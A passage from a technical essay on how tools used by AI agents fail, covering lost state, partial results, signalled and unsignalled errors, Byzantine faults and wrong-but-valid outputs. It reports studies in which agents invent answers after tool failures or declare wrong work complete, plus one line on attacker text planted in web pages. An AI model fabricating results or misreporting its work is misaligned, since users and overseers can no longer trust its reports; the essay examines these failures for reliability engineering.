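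Tools can also lose their state without a crash. MCP used to have sessions, and a server could attach a browser or a shopping cart to a session so that later calls would find it. But the standard did not specify how long a session lasts, so a server's author could not know how long a client would keep one. Alexander reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, so anything attached to the session was gone by the next call. Most desktop applications kept one session until they closed, so separate conversations shared the same cart and then lost it on restart.

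The July 2026 version of MCP removed sessions. A server that needs to keep state can now create a *handle*, an identifier such as `bsk_a1b2c3` for a shopping basket, which the model passes back with each later call. If the sandbox in the example used handles, the agent would name the old sandbox when it added the hotel bill, and the server could reply that this sandbox no longer exists. The agent would then know to enter the flight again. Alexander advises servers to say plainly that a handle has expired, because a vague "invalid argument" typically leads to retries or failure. Servers don't have to follow this advice, and one that quietly creates an empty sandbox under the old handle would mislead the agent just as before.

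Temporal, whose software lets long-running programs survive crashes, also makes the loss explicit. One of its connectors for agents gives each tool session its own worker process. The connector treats a worker as gone if it does not pick up a call in time, and as having died mid-session if it stops sending regular heartbeat signals. In both cases the software cannot restore what the worker held in memory, so it raises an error for the calling program to handle.

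The agent can lose its memory while the tool keeps its state. When a conversation grows too long, many agents replace the older part with a summary. If the summary leaves out the handle, the agent can no longer reach its basket. Alexander suggests that servers offer a tool that lists what the agent has created.

### Pages read too early

When an agent reads a web page before its content has loaded, the result looks like an early timing failure. Many pages arrive as an empty frame, and a script then fetches the content. If the agent's browser tool reads a bank's exchange-rate page after half a second, it may return the word "Loading" instead of the rate, or yesterday's rate of 1.09, which the page displays until the script replaces it with 1.10.

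But the timing class covers only correct responses. If the tool's job is to return today's rate, both of these responses are incorrect, so they are value failures. If its job is only to return whatever the page shows at that moment, the tool has not failed, and the agent called it too soon.

The early timing class does fit the signal that the tool waits for. Browsers report when a page has loaded, which can happen before the page's scripts have fetched their data. If the tool takes this report as a sign that the rate is ready, the right signal has come too early and causes a value failure in the tool. A developer can have the tool wait until a number appears in the rate field. That rules out "Loading" but not 1.09, which is already a number.

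### Partial results

Some answers arrive on time with part of their content missing. Before the agent files the hotel bill, it might check whether the employee has already claimed it. Suppose there are 73 earlier claims and the tool returns 50 at a time, with a *cursor*, a marker the agent can send back to get the next page. An agent that reads only the first page may miss an earlier claim for the same bill and file a duplicate. That is the agent's mistake, since the tool worked correctly. If the tool cuts the list off at 50 and provides no cursor, the tool has failed.

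By Cristian's definitions this is a value failure, because the agent made one request and received one wrong answer. One could also reasonably call it 23 omissions, one for each missing claim. The second description is more useful for choosing a check, because it suggests comparing the number of claims received with a total from the tool. But it can also mislead, because the usual defence against omissions is a time limit, which would not catch this failure since the answer arrived on time.

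Even an agent that fetches every page can miss a claim. Suppose the cursor means "start at item 51", and somebody deletes one of the first 50 claims after the agent has read the first page. Every later claim moves up one place, so the claim that was number 51 becomes number 50 and the agent never sees it. MCP uses cursors for its own lists, such as the list of tools, and Alexander's proposal leaves open whether such a list has to stay the same while a client reads through it.

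Sometimes the agent's own software causes the omission. According to *Environment variables*, Claude Code cuts the middle out of shell command output that exceeds a maximum length. The shell has returned everything, so a developer who tests only the shell will not find the omission. The faults that Iannillo and colleagues injected did not include truncated or partial results, so their experiments do not show how an agent would handle a list of claims that stops at 50.

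## What do failure domain and detectability say about a tool's output?

Suppose the claims tool had returned its 50 claims with a note that 23 more were missing. The agent could then have asked for the rest, or told the employee that its check was incomplete. By Cristian's definitions the list is a value failure with or without the note. The taxonomy that Avižienis and colleagues published in 2004 separates the two cases, because it describes every failure from four viewpoints:

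- *Domain* is what is wrong with the service: its content, its timing or both.
- *Detectability* is whether the system warns its users of the failure.
- *Consistency* is whether all users see the same thing, which matters for Byzantine failures.
- *Consequences* are the harm that the failure does to its surroundings.

A ladder ranks failures in a single order, whereas each viewpoint classifies them separately. If the tool returns 261.60 with a warning that the rate is old, the failure's detectability changes but its domain does not. If the figure goes into a draft that nobody uses, only the consequences change.

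Avižienis and colleagues call a failure minor if the harm costs about as much as correct service is worth, and catastrophic if it costs orders of magnitude more. An underpayment of 2.40 dollars is minor. If the tool returns 26400 and the company pays that sum, it loses 26,136 dollars on a service that saves a clerk a few minutes. The tool's supplier cannot judge severity on its own, because severity depends on what the agent does with the figure.

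Failure domain and detectability are not completely independent. A tool that sends nothing cannot send a warning, so another component has to report the failure. For example, the operating system can report that a local server's process has ended.

### Domain

A *content failure* is wrong information, such as 261.60 instead of 264.00. A *timing failure* is information that arrives too early or too late, or lasts for the wrong length of time. When content and timing are both wrong, the failure is a *halt failure* if the service stops and users see no further activity. Otherwise it is an *erratic failure*, such as babbling, in which a component sends meaningless messages at random moments.

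A halted service can still display a value. Suppose the bank's feed displays the current exchange rate all day and then freezes at 1.09. For a program that watches the feed, the service has halted, because the figure no longer changes. For the agent, which calls the currency tool once and receives 261.60, this is a content failure.

This scheme does not have separate classes for crashes and omissions, which are both silences but differ in persistence. It also oddly counts a reply of 261.60 after four minutes as an erratic failure, because the content and timing are both wrong and the service has not halted, even though the tool has sent only one number.

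### Detectability

A failure is *signalled* if a mechanism in the system detects it and warns the users, and *unsignalled* otherwise. The ladder has no natural place for this distinction. Suppose the bank's feed is down and the currency tool replies within a second that no rate is available. The nearest class is value failure, because the prompt reply rules out a crash, an omission or a timing failure. But that class also contains the wrong value 261.60. Iannillo and colleagues, who use only content and timing classes, likewise count explicit errors as content failures. Yet a few lines of code can recognise an error flag, but not that 261.60 is wrong.

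One could instead write the error message into the tool's specification, so that returning it doesn't count as a failure. That keeps the ladder consistent, but the employee still has no dollar figure. The ladder accounts for detectability in the fail-stop class, but only for components that stop. A tool that reports an error and answers the next call normally similarly lets the agent detect the failure, but without stopping.

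"Detectability" is a slightly misleading name, because a user can sometimes detect a failure that the system has not signalled. For example, if a tool's reply breaks off in the middle of a field, the client's parser will usually reject it.

The mechanism that checks for failures can also fail, either by missing a failure or by raising a *false alarm* when there is none. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes missed failures in a personal-assistant system. Wu's monitoring software looked for each check's code in one field of a file, but 67 checks had their code in a field with a different name. For months, the software ran empty code for those checks and reported that they had passed.

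Suppose a tool files the hotel claim, then fails to email a confirmation and returns an error. If the tool's job is to file claims, the error is a false alarm because the tool has done its job. An agent that believes the error may file the claim again.

A system in a *degraded mode* has not failed completely but offers only part of its service. Avižienis and colleagues mention slow, limited and emergency service, and expect the system to tell its users which mode it is in. The currency tool could have a degraded mode that uses yesterday's rate when the feed is down. If the result is marked as stale, the agent can decide whether an old rate is good enough; otherwise it just receives a wrong amount. In Wu's system, a component could not find a file it needed and ran without its usual filtering for five days, reporting the change only in a log that nobody read.

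### Explicit error replies

Remote tools and the APIs they depend on commonly use HTTP, the web's protocol, in which every reply has a three-digit status code. The definition of a code in the 500s nearly matches that of a signalled failure. According to Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke (2022), in *5xx Server Error*, such a code means the server is "aware that it has erred" or cannot do what the client asked. The server should also indicate whether the condition is temporary or permanent.

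Even so, a status code does not settle whether the tool has failed, because that depends on the tool's function:

- **503 (service unavailable).** http.dev's *Retry-After* gives overload and maintenance as reasons for this code. Overload is a signalled failure if the tool should have coped with the traffic. Planned maintenance is what Avižienis and colleagues call a service shutdown, a deliberate halt by somebody with the authority to order it.
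- **429 (too many requests).** If the supplier allows 100 calls an hour, refusing the 101st is correct service. If the tool miscounts and refuses the 40th, it has failed and signalled the failure.
- **403 (forbidden).** A tool that refuses to show the agent a colleague's private claims is working correctly. A tool that refuses because an administrator entered the wrong permissions has failed from the agent's point of view, and the reply is again the signal.

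HTTP responses with status 429 or 503 can include a Retry-After field, which specifies how long the client should wait. This gives the agent some information about how long the failure may persist.

MCP's error results contain less information for software to act on. In *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, Mehan (2026) provoked 21 failures on ten MCP servers, mostly by calling tools that did not exist or passing arguments of the wrong type. Eight came back as protocol errors and ten as results with `isError` set to true. The other three looked like successes to software because only their text described a failure.

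A program that reads only the typed fields could therefore recognise 18 of the 21 failures. In eight cases it could also determine that the request needed repair, but it could never identify the specific cause. A reader of the text could recognise all 21 and find the cause of 19. None of the results included how long to wait or whether repeating the call was safe. However, Mehan avoided triggering rate limits and timeouts, where this information matters most.

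Whether a failure is signalled depends partly on who reads the result. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* classifies failures by the status field. If a tool returns "ok" with the text "[REDACTED]" in place of the value, the failure counts as unsignalled, even though a model that reads the word has some warning.

### Twelve outputs on two dimensions

The table classifies outputs that the expense agent might receive. A failure counts as signalled here if a status code, a flag or another field made for the purpose reports it. An error message in place of a result counts as a content failure, as it does for Iannillo and colleagues. (One could also call it a halt with a warning attached, since no conversion arrives.)

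| Output | What happened | Domain | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | The server hangs | Halt (silence) | Unsignalled |
| 264.00 after four minutes | The server was overloaded | Timing (late) | Unsignalled |
| `isError: true`, "No rate available" | The bank's feed is down | Content | Signalled |
| Success status, "No rate available" in the body | The bank's feed is down | Content | Unsignalled to software, visible in the text |
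| Empty list of earlier claims | The search failed | Content | Unsignalled |
| Empty list of earlier claims | The search found nothing | No failure | Nothing to signal |
| `"total": 264.00` | The supplier renamed the field `amount` | Content | Unsignalled |
| `240 EUR = 26` | The end of the reply is missing | Content | Unsignalled |
| 261.60 | The tool used yesterday's cached rate | Content | Unsignalled |
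| 261.60, with a field marking the rate as stale | The tool used yesterday's cached rate | Content (degraded mode) | Signalled |
| `isError: true` | The tool filed the claim, but its confirmation email failed | No failure | False alarm |
| 403 for a colleague's claims | The agent has no right to see them | No failure | Nothing to signal |

The two empty lists are identical, so the agent cannot tell from the output alone whether a failure occurred. In *AgentCheck*, a workbench for testing agents against injected faults, Mazumder and Lia (2026) expect an agent to treat an unexplained empty result as missing information, not as evidence that nothing exists. This rule is sensible for the fifth row, but in the sixth it makes the agent doubt a correct answer. A better remedy is for the tool to report that it completed the search.

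People also mistake empty output for a normal result. Wu spent weeks investigating a backup that had failed for 60 days because the operating system was denying it access to a disk. The system was also blocking some of the diagnostic programs, which returned empty output that Wu recorded as normal. Wu's programs now label denied access explicitly.

The renamed field would break an ordinary program that looks for `amount`. A language model may well understand `total`, and then the failure does no harm. If the supplier announced the change in advance, the fault arguably lies with whoever did not update the agent.

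The stale rate is a content failure, even though 1.09 was correct yesterday, because the reply arrived on time. MCP has a standard freshness field that tells clients how long they may reuse a result. Anthropic requires it for some results, such as lists of tools and the contents of resources, but not for the results of tool calls, so the currency tool's author would have to add a field for the age of the rate.

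### The path of a signal

An agent can use a signal only if it reaches the model's input text or code that acts on it. On the way, the signal passes through the tool's code, the MCP server and client, and the agent framework. If the currency tool requests a rate from the bank's feed and receives a 429 with an instruction to wait 30 seconds, what happens next depends on how the programmer wrote the tool.

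If the programmer lets the problem raise an exception, MCP's TypeScript developer kit converts it into a result with `isError` set to true and the exception's message as the text. MCP has no standard field for the waiting time, so the model receives the 30-second figure only if the message includes it. Model Context Protocol advises developers to put such hints in the text, because the model has no other information to use.

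The programmer might instead catch the exception and use the cached rate, perhaps to make the tool more reliable. The tool then returns 261.60 with `isError` set to false. Its failure is unsignalled to the agent, even though the feed signalled its refusal to the tool.

Wu traced a real case in which an error message lost its status as an error and became data. A nightly job used language models to summarise notes and look for patterns across them. One malformed character in the notes started this chain:

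| Step | What it passed on | Status of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| The job sends a broken request to the software that connects it to the models | HTTP 400 (bad request) | Signalled |
| The job's logging function writes the error to the output channel meant for results | "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" | Error text among the data |
| The calling program stores that output as a summary | The same text, in a cache of summaries | Unsignalled |
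| A model looks for patterns in the summaries | An analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" | Unsignalled |
| The system sends the analysis to the user | A routine digest | Unsignalled |

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models. The crisis did not exist. The most important of Wu's several repairs was to send log messages to the separate error channel.

An error signal can also arrive without an explanation of its cause. In another of Wu's incidents, a model provider refused requests because the system had used up its free quota, and said so in its reply. One program wrapped the reply in a 502 error, the next did not read the body of that error, and a third reduced what was left to a code and a short phrase. On two consecutive days, Wu received an alert that read "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", with nothing to suggest that the quota was the problem.

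A protocol's rules can also misdirect signals. MCP's June 2025 version assigned "invalid arguments" to protocol errors and "invalid input data" to tool errors, and servers interpreted the difference inconsistently. An error message about "EURO" could go out as a protocol error and never reach the model. MCP now requires servers to report all such mistakes as tool errors, and Anthropic gives this loss of useful feedback as one reason. Servers that connect other kinds of API to MCP also have to translate signals. Apollo GraphQL's *Error Handling* explains how one server does this for GraphQL, a query language for APIs.

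The last part of the path is inside the agent. One of the three frameworks that Iannillo and colleagues tested adds error messages to a running record, and a language model summarises the record when it gets too long. An error can disappear if the summary leaves it out.

A layer can also add a signal that the tool did not give. If the tool's output schema requires `amount`, a client that checks results against the schema will reject a result that contains only `total`, and can report an error to the framework. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* proposes converting unsignalled failures into signalled ones at the tool's boundary in this way, but does not test it. The check would catch missing or malformed values, but not a well-formed wrong value such as 261.60.

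### Two meanings of "silent"

Avižienis and colleagues call a failure *silent* when the service delivers nothing at all. Engineers may even aim for a *fail-silent* system, whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, only silent ones. Its users are safer than those of a system that delivers erratic output.

Papers on agents often use "silent" for a wrong output that arrives without a warning, which would be an unsignalled content failure in the 2004 taxonomy. Mazumder and Lia use it this way for stale and contradictory data, and *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test of agents that plan with large sets of tools, uses it for plausible wrong values. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) instead uses "quiet" for such values, and found that agents notice explicit errors much more often. Iannillo and colleagues use "silent" in both senses, with "silent drop" for a call that never returns and "silent content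 modes" for failures that return wrong results.

Other authors apply "silent" to the whole agent. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), an agent fails silently when it invents an answer after a tool fails, even if the tool clearly reported the failure. Wu calls any failure silent if its error signal never reaches a person in a usable form. That includes the 502 alert, which reached a person but did not help, and a 13-hour period in which users received no replies.

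A developer who reads that a currency tool "fails silently" and takes the phrase in its 2004 sense may choose the wrong defence and set a time limit on each call, which won't catch an incorrect result such as 261.60.

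## When is a failing tool Byzantine?

Whether a currency tool is Byzantine when it returns 261.60 instead of 264.00 without any warning depends on which of two meanings the word has. In the ladder of failure classes, "Byzantine" means arbitrary, so it covers this failure and every other. For Avižienis and colleagues, a Byzantine failure is an *inconsistent* one, in which different users of a service see different things, so a tool that returns 261.60 to everybody is not Byzantine in this sense. Driscoll also uses the narrower meaning in *Murphy Was an Optimist*, a set of slides on rare failures in critical systems, and warns that "Byzantine" is not a synonym for "bizarre".

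### The three generals

Both meanings go back to *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). In its story, generals camped around an enemy city must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. The paper introduces the problem with failed components that send "conflicting information" to different parts of a system, which is the inconsistent meaning. It also lets the traitors "do anything they wish", which is the arbitrary meaning. Lamport later wrote that the paper's main purpose was to give the problem its new name, because he had seen how much attention a good story could attract.

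The two meanings are easy to confuse because a solution has to work whatever the traitors do, and the difficulty comes from conflicting messages. If a traitor had to send everyone the same order, the loyal generals could always agree by obeying it.

Lamport and colleagues reduce the problem to a commander who sends an order to the other generals, his lieutenants. A solution must meet two conditions. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order he sent. With a commander and two lieutenants, a single traitor makes this impossible:

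1. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because the commander is loyal.
2. Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports his order. Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as before and cannot tell the two situations apart, so he must attack again.
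3. The same reasoning applies to Lieutenant 2. Whenever the commander orders him to retreat, he must retreat, whatever Lieutenant 1 tells him.
4. Under the traitorous commander, Lieutenant 1 therefore attacks and Lieutenant 2 retreats. Both are loyal, yet they have obeyed different orders.

More messages do not help if the traitor repeats the same lies. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments like this one are unreliable, because equally plausible ones have "proved" false results, but a rigorous proof exists for this case. They also show that approximate agreement is no easier. If three generals could agree on a time of attack to within ten minutes, the commander could send one o'clock to mean "attack" and two o'clock to mean "retreat", which would solve the original problem. A fourth general makes agreement possible, as a fourth machine did for the exchange rate.

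### Byzantine faults without traitors

Ordinary hardware can produce Byzantine behaviour, although the story suggests malice. On 13 May 2008, a space shuttle was taking on fuel for mission STS-124 when one of its four control computers began to disagree with the other three. Three seconds later, a second computer disagreed with the rest. During troubleshooting, the last two also split, so no two computers agreed. Driscoll reports that all four computers and the links between them were working correctly. The fault was a cracked diode in a unit that sent data to all four.

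NASA's *Test Stories* explains how one crack could have this effect. The cracked diode behaved like a capacitor, which weakened some bits in each message. The computers' receivers differed slightly in sensitivity, so one computer missed bits that the others could still read. As the crack widened, more of the computers missed bits. Four computers were enough to tolerate one such fault, but the shuttle's fault-handling software did not deal with it correctly.

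NASA gives other examples. In a laboratory, a technician once fitted the wrong resistors to the end of a shuttle data bus, and the reflected signals split the four computers two against two. In another case, researchers bombarded a communication chip with heavy ions, and it began to send messages slightly too early. Chips with fast clocks accepted these messages and chips with slow clocks rejected them, which divided the network into two groups that could not communicate with each other.

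These incidents show that Byzantine faults happen by accident, but not how often. Driscoll argues that designers are poor judges of how often they happen. He estimates that a designer halfway through a career has less than 5,000 hours of hands-on experience with real systems, while a safety-critical system may be allowed only one failure in ten million to a billion hours. This argument is weaker for an expense agent, which can tolerate far more failures than a shuttle, and whose developer can record thousands of calls in a week.

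Agents can also disagree about a message that reached all of them intact. Lamport and colleagues point out that connecting every processor to the same wire does not guarantee agreement, because some may read a marginal signal as 0 and others as 1. Language models could likewise read ambiguous text differently. If a tool returns "264,000", one model may read the comma as a decimal point, as in much of Europe, and another as a thousands separator.

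Text that an attacker writes into a web page to mislead agents is a malicious fault, as Avižienis and colleagues define the term.

### Which users see different things?

Avižienis and colleagues define consistency only for a system with two or more users. A failure is consistent if all users perceive the same incorrect service, and inconsistent if they perceive the service differently, in which case some may receive correct service. If one agent makes one call and gets 261.60, the failure is neither consistent nor inconsistent. To apply the distinction to a tool, a developer has to decide whose view to compare with the agent's.

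Suppose two agents share a tool. The expense agent receives 261.60 from it, while an agent that checks claims for the accounts department receives 264.00. This failure is inconsistent, and the second agent can notice that the claim is wrong. If both had received 261.60, the claim would have passed. Inconsistent failures make agreement harder, but they leave a discrepancy that somebody can find.

This helps only if an agent can reach the good copy of the information. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) injected faults into the messages that agents send each other. One arrangement of agents still completed 53.0% of its tasks, compared with about 3% for two others, mainly because it often kept another route to the evidence. When the same fault reached every route, the agents could not recover the evidence.

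A well-documented inconsistent failure comes from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites. As Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, describes, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's bot detection needs. The file now exceeded a limit in the proxy, the software that processes each request. Cloudflare was moving customers from an old proxy to a new one at the time, and the effect depended on which one a customer had:

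| Customer | What the customer saw | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| On the new proxy | HTTP 5xx errors | Signalled |
| On the old proxy, with rules that block bots | No errors, but a bot score of zero for all traffic, so the rules also blocked people | Unsignalled |
| On the old proxy, without such rules | No effect | None visible |

The engineers at first wrongly suspected an attack. The same bad file gave some customers an explicit error, others a wrong value and others nothing unusual, so no single customer could have described the whole failure.

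Users can also see different things when nothing has failed. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes tests in which 437 volunteers in four cities filled shopping carts on Instacart, a grocery delivery service. Volunteers in each test chose the same items from the same store at the same time. Consumer Reports, which took part, found more than one price for 74% of products. A dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Instacart said it had assigned the prices at random, and it has since ended such price tests, according to Fortune (2025). If the service is meant to show each shopper the price that shopper will pay, all five prices were correct. Two shopping agents that were shown different prices and compared them would wrongly conclude that at least one was a mistake.

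The same problem arises between an agent and the person it works for. Suppose an employee asks an agent what a hotel room will cost. The hotel's website shows a company rate of 240 euros to the employee, who is logged in, and 270 euros to the agent, which is not. A site may also set its prices or currency by the visitor's location, and the agent's browser may run in a data centre abroad. The website has worked correctly for both visitors, but the agent's browser tool has failed if its job was to find the price the employee would pay.

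Some sites deliberately treat automated visitors differently. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes *cloaking*, in which a server chooses content based on the visitor's identity. The server may check the browser's stated name, the network address, or whether the visitor runs the page's scripts. Sites can recognise agents, since a classifier in *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) separated agents, crawlers and people with 100% accuracy on the researchers' own test site.

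The different treatment is often an open refusal. Cloudflare began to block AI crawlers by default in July 2025, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). For *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026), Sakib, Akram and colleagues sent automated browsers to 2,000 popular websites. With a standard automation tool, refusals increased after the first page, so a developer who tests only home pages will underestimate them. Modifying the tool to avoid detection largely prevented the increase.

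Sakib and colleagues also compared the agents' visits with those of 26 people on the same pages. The agents encountered 82–87% of the tracking companies that the people did, but about half of what the agents recorded was absent from the human visits, partly because agents often accepted cookie banners, which loaded more scripts. The study measured trackers rather than text or prices, so it does not show how often an agent reads a different price from the one its user would see.

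An agent can also compare two readings of its own. During the Cloudflare outage, a database cluster regenerated the file every five minutes, and the file was bad only if the query ran on a part of the cluster that already had the new permissions. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services, observed that the same test might succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45. With only one user, this is an intermittent failure rather than an inconsistent one, although both are caused by copies that are out of sync.

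Two readings may differ even when nothing is faulty. Lamport and colleagues note that if two processors read a working clock while it advances, one may get the old time and the other the new time. Likewise, if an agent receives 264.00 and then 261.60, the exchange rate may have changed between the readings. A timestamp on each rate would help the agent tell such a change from a fault.

Finally, two endpoints of one service (addresses that accept different requests) may contradict each other. Suppose one endpoint of the currency tool gives today's rate as 1.10, while another still uses yesterday's rate and converts 240 to 261.60. The agent can multiply 240 by 1.10, get 264.00 and see that something is wrong. In the 2004 scheme this is a content failure of the conversion endpoint, and it is consistent if every user gets the same two answers, even though those answers contradict each other.

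### Why the usual defence rarely fits

Any wrong tool can be called Byzantine in the sense of arbitrary failure, and a design that assumes arbitrary failures has a fault model that covers every failure. But the label applies equally to a tool that never answers, so it doesn't help a developer choose between a time limit and a check on the amount. It also suggests replication with agreement among the copies, a defence that an agent usually cannot use.

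The defence is practical. Castro and Liskov's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002) describes a replicated file system that tolerated arbitrary failures and ran between 2% faster and 24% slower than ordinary unreplicated ones. But the defence works only if fewer than a third of the replicas are faulty, their failures are not strongly correlated, and the replicas are deterministic, meaning that they produce the same results when they process the same requests in the same order.

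An agent that calls one outside API has a single replica, so it cannot tolerate a fault in that replica. The supplier could run four copies behind the API, which would protect the agent if one machine held an old rate. This would not protect against a programming mistake such as dividing by the rate, because replication cannot hide a bug that affects every copy at once, as Castro and Liskov acknowledge. They suggest running different implementations, but whether those would make different mistakes is a separate question.

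Many tools are not deterministic. Two working copies of a currency tool may fetch live rates a second apart and return 264.00 and 264.02, which an exact comparison would treat as a disagreement. Comparison is harder if the tool is itself a language model, because its answers vary even when nothing is wrong. In August and September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude reported degraded or inconsistent answers. The problem looked like normal variation at first, but three separate infrastructure bugs were causing it (InfoQ, 2025).

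Running the agreement protocol among several agents would not help either. Lamport and colleagues treat a device that supplies data, such as a radar, as the commander. An outside tool has the same role, so if it sent 261.60 to every agent, they would all agree on that value even if it were wrong.

A more modest aim is to detect a fault without hiding its effects. In *The Fault Detection Problem*, Haeberlen and Kuznetsov judge each machine against the known algorithm it should follow. In their example, two machines each send a number from 1 to 10 to a third, which adds them and sends the sum to a fourth. If the fourth machine receives 23, at least one of the others must be faulty, because the sum cannot exceed 20, but the fourth machine cannot tell which. If the true sum is 12 and it receives 15, it has no evidence of a fault. An agent that receives 261.60 has the same problem, and it often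 does not know the tool's algorithm.

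## Where do wrong-but-valid outputs fall outside the classical classes?

A *wrong-but-valid output* passes every format and type check and carries no error signal, but is wrong for the task. The currency tool's 261.60 is an example if the correct amount is 264.00. The classical classes include such outputs as value failures on the ladder and as unsignalled content failures in the 2004 taxonomy. But each class is a kind of departure from correct service, so a developer can't apply it when nobody has settled which output is correct. The outputs of many tool calls fall outside the classes for this reason.

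### Valid outputs and correct outputs

Let *x* be a tool call that an agent makes for a particular task, *V*(*x*) the set of outputs that satisfy the tool's output schema, and *C*(*x*) the set of outputs that are correct for the task. Suppose every correct output is valid, so *C*(*x*) is a subset of *V*(*x*). (An output with a renamed field is an exception, since its value may be right even though it doesn't match the schema.) A wrong-but-valid output is in *V*(*x*) but not in *C*(*x*).

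For the hotel bill, the schema requires a number and a currency code, so *V*(*x*) contains every amount in every currency, while *C*(*x*) contains only 264.00 US dollars. A schema check can show that an output is in *V*(*x*), but not that it is in *C*(*x*).

The agent can detect a wrong-but-valid output only if it has, or can get, evidence that distinguishes it from a correct one. Without that evidence, more reasoning won't reveal the error. The table applies this to three wrong results for the hotel bill.

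| What the agent knows | Amounts that could be correct | 26400 | 218.18 | 261.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the output schema | Any number | Undetectable | Undetectable | Undetectable |
| Today's rate is between 1.00 and 1.20 | 240.00 to 288.00 | Detectable | Detectable | Undetectable |
| Today's rate is 1.10 | 264.00 | Detectable | Detectable | Detectable |

A language model may know the range in the second row from its training. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example from arithmetic. Someone who multiplies 120 by 131 on a calculator can expect a result around 10,000 that ends in zero, and can reject some wrong answers without knowing the right one. The paper also lists less direct signs of trouble, such as two tools that contradict each other. INTERSECT's *Error and Failure Notification and Handling*, part of the documentation for a system that connects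 scientific instruments, states more generally that detection typically needs extra information to verify the correct state.

Sometimes the agent can produce the evidence itself. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tests agents that write code for mechanical parts from text descriptions. The parts have exact dimensions, so a program can check whether each one is correct. Agents that wrote a part in a single attempt declared a valid but wrong part complete 14.1% of the time, though this is a rough estimate from only 13 tasks. When the software required agents to measure the part before declaring it complete, the rate fell to 3.2% (5 of 156 attempts). Agents that received the same feedback without this requirement delivered 14 valid but wrong parts, so agents can miss errors that are detectable in principle.

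*C*(*x*) depends on the task as well as on the arguments of the call. If the employee only wants to know whether the bill is under a 300-dollar limit, 261.60 serves as well as 264.00. Sun and colleagues express this idea with a threshold. With *o* for the tool's output, *o*\* for the ideal output and *d* for the distance between them, an error is critical to the task if

*d*(*o*, *o*\*) > ε

because the agent then performs worse than it would have with the ideal output. For instance, a robot that has to pick up an apple does not need the apple's exact coordinates.

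A single threshold does not always work, though. In one case from *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of wrong tool results in e-commerce, the correct average watch time is 64 seconds and the wrong value is 77. Both are above the 60 seconds that the task requires, so the error of 13 seconds does no harm. But if the tool returned 59, an error of 5 seconds would change the outcome. A set can express this, because *C*(*x*) contains every value above 60. Harmless errors were a minority in RITE, where an automatic judge found that the wrong value would change the result of the task in 146 of 167 cases.

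### Four ways for a valid output to be wrong

In the simplest case, the value contradicts a clear specification. Suppose the currency tool's description specifies conversion at today's published rate, and the tool returns 218.18 because it divides by 1.10 instead of multiplying. The classical classes describe this failure completely. Anyone who knows the day's rate can show that the tool is wrong, and the supplier has to repair it.

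A value can also meet the specification without meeting the user's need, as 261.60 does if the description specifies only "the most recent stored rate". Avižienis and colleagues divide specification faults into omissions and commissions. A description that does not limit the age of the rate contains an omission fault, while one that gives the wrong unit for the amount contains a commission fault. They also warn that off-the-shelf components may come with incomplete or incorrect specifications. Most tools are off-the-shelf components for an agent's developer, who did not write them and often cannot change them.

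Li and Guo (2026), in *SilentProbe*, examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 published API descriptions. Only 15.2% of the parameters had any constraint that a program could check, such as a list of permitted values, and 40.1% of the descriptions had at least one constraint that appeared only in prose. Li and Guo then sent altered requests to live commercial services from 27 suppliers, through a platform run by their own company. The services returned an explicit error in all 111 cases where a request broke a machine-checkable constraint, but failed silently in 44 of the 61 cases where it broke a constraint that existed only in prose.

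Suppose the claims tool has a `status` field that accepts only "open" and "paid", but these words are listed only in the description, and the schema allows any text. If the agent searches for "reimbursed" claims, the tool may return an empty list, and the agent may conclude that nobody has claimed the hotel bill before. When Li and Guo moved permitted words like these into the schema, silent failures fell from 88 of 88 cases to 0 of 89. They broke the constraints deliberately, so their figures do not measure how often agents send such requests in ordinary use. The supplier could also argue that the agent should have read the description, so the blame may be shared.

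For some tasks, nobody has defined correctness. An agent might ask a search tool for the best hotels near a conference, or ask another model to summarise the company's travel policy. Two careful people could disagree about which rankings or summaries are acceptable, and so define *C*(*x*) differently.

RITE gives some evidence of how large such disagreements can be. Three people judged each of 100 agent runs. The majority accepted the final answer in 89 runs, and the automatic judge accepted it in 69. The people and the judge both had the correct reference evidence, so the gap came mainly from different standards. Zhang, Lin and colleagues suggest that people sometimes accepted answers that were broadly responsive, while the judge required support for every claim that mattered to the task. The people also disagreed among themselves in 20 runs. The answers came from agents rather than tools,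 but an agent can use another agent as a tool.

Correctness is usually defined for at least some outputs, even when people disagree about others. If the travel policy limits hotel bills to 300 dollars, a summary that gives the limit as 3,000 is clearly wrong. A developer can reduce the number of disputed outputs by adding a rule, such as requiring every figure in the summary to appear in the policy. A summary that breaks this rule is then an ordinary value failure.

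Finally, the tool may correctly answer a wrongly framed call. If the agent swaps the two currencies and asks for 240 dollars in euros, the tool correctly returns 218.18. The tool that divides by mistake returns the same number, but here the error is the agent's. The currency code distinguishes the two cases, since it is "EUR" after the swapped call and "USD" after the wrong division. Sun and colleagues likewise attribute a bad output to the arguments, missing context or the tool itself, and stress that well-formed arguments with the wrong content can cause errors that spread unnoticed.

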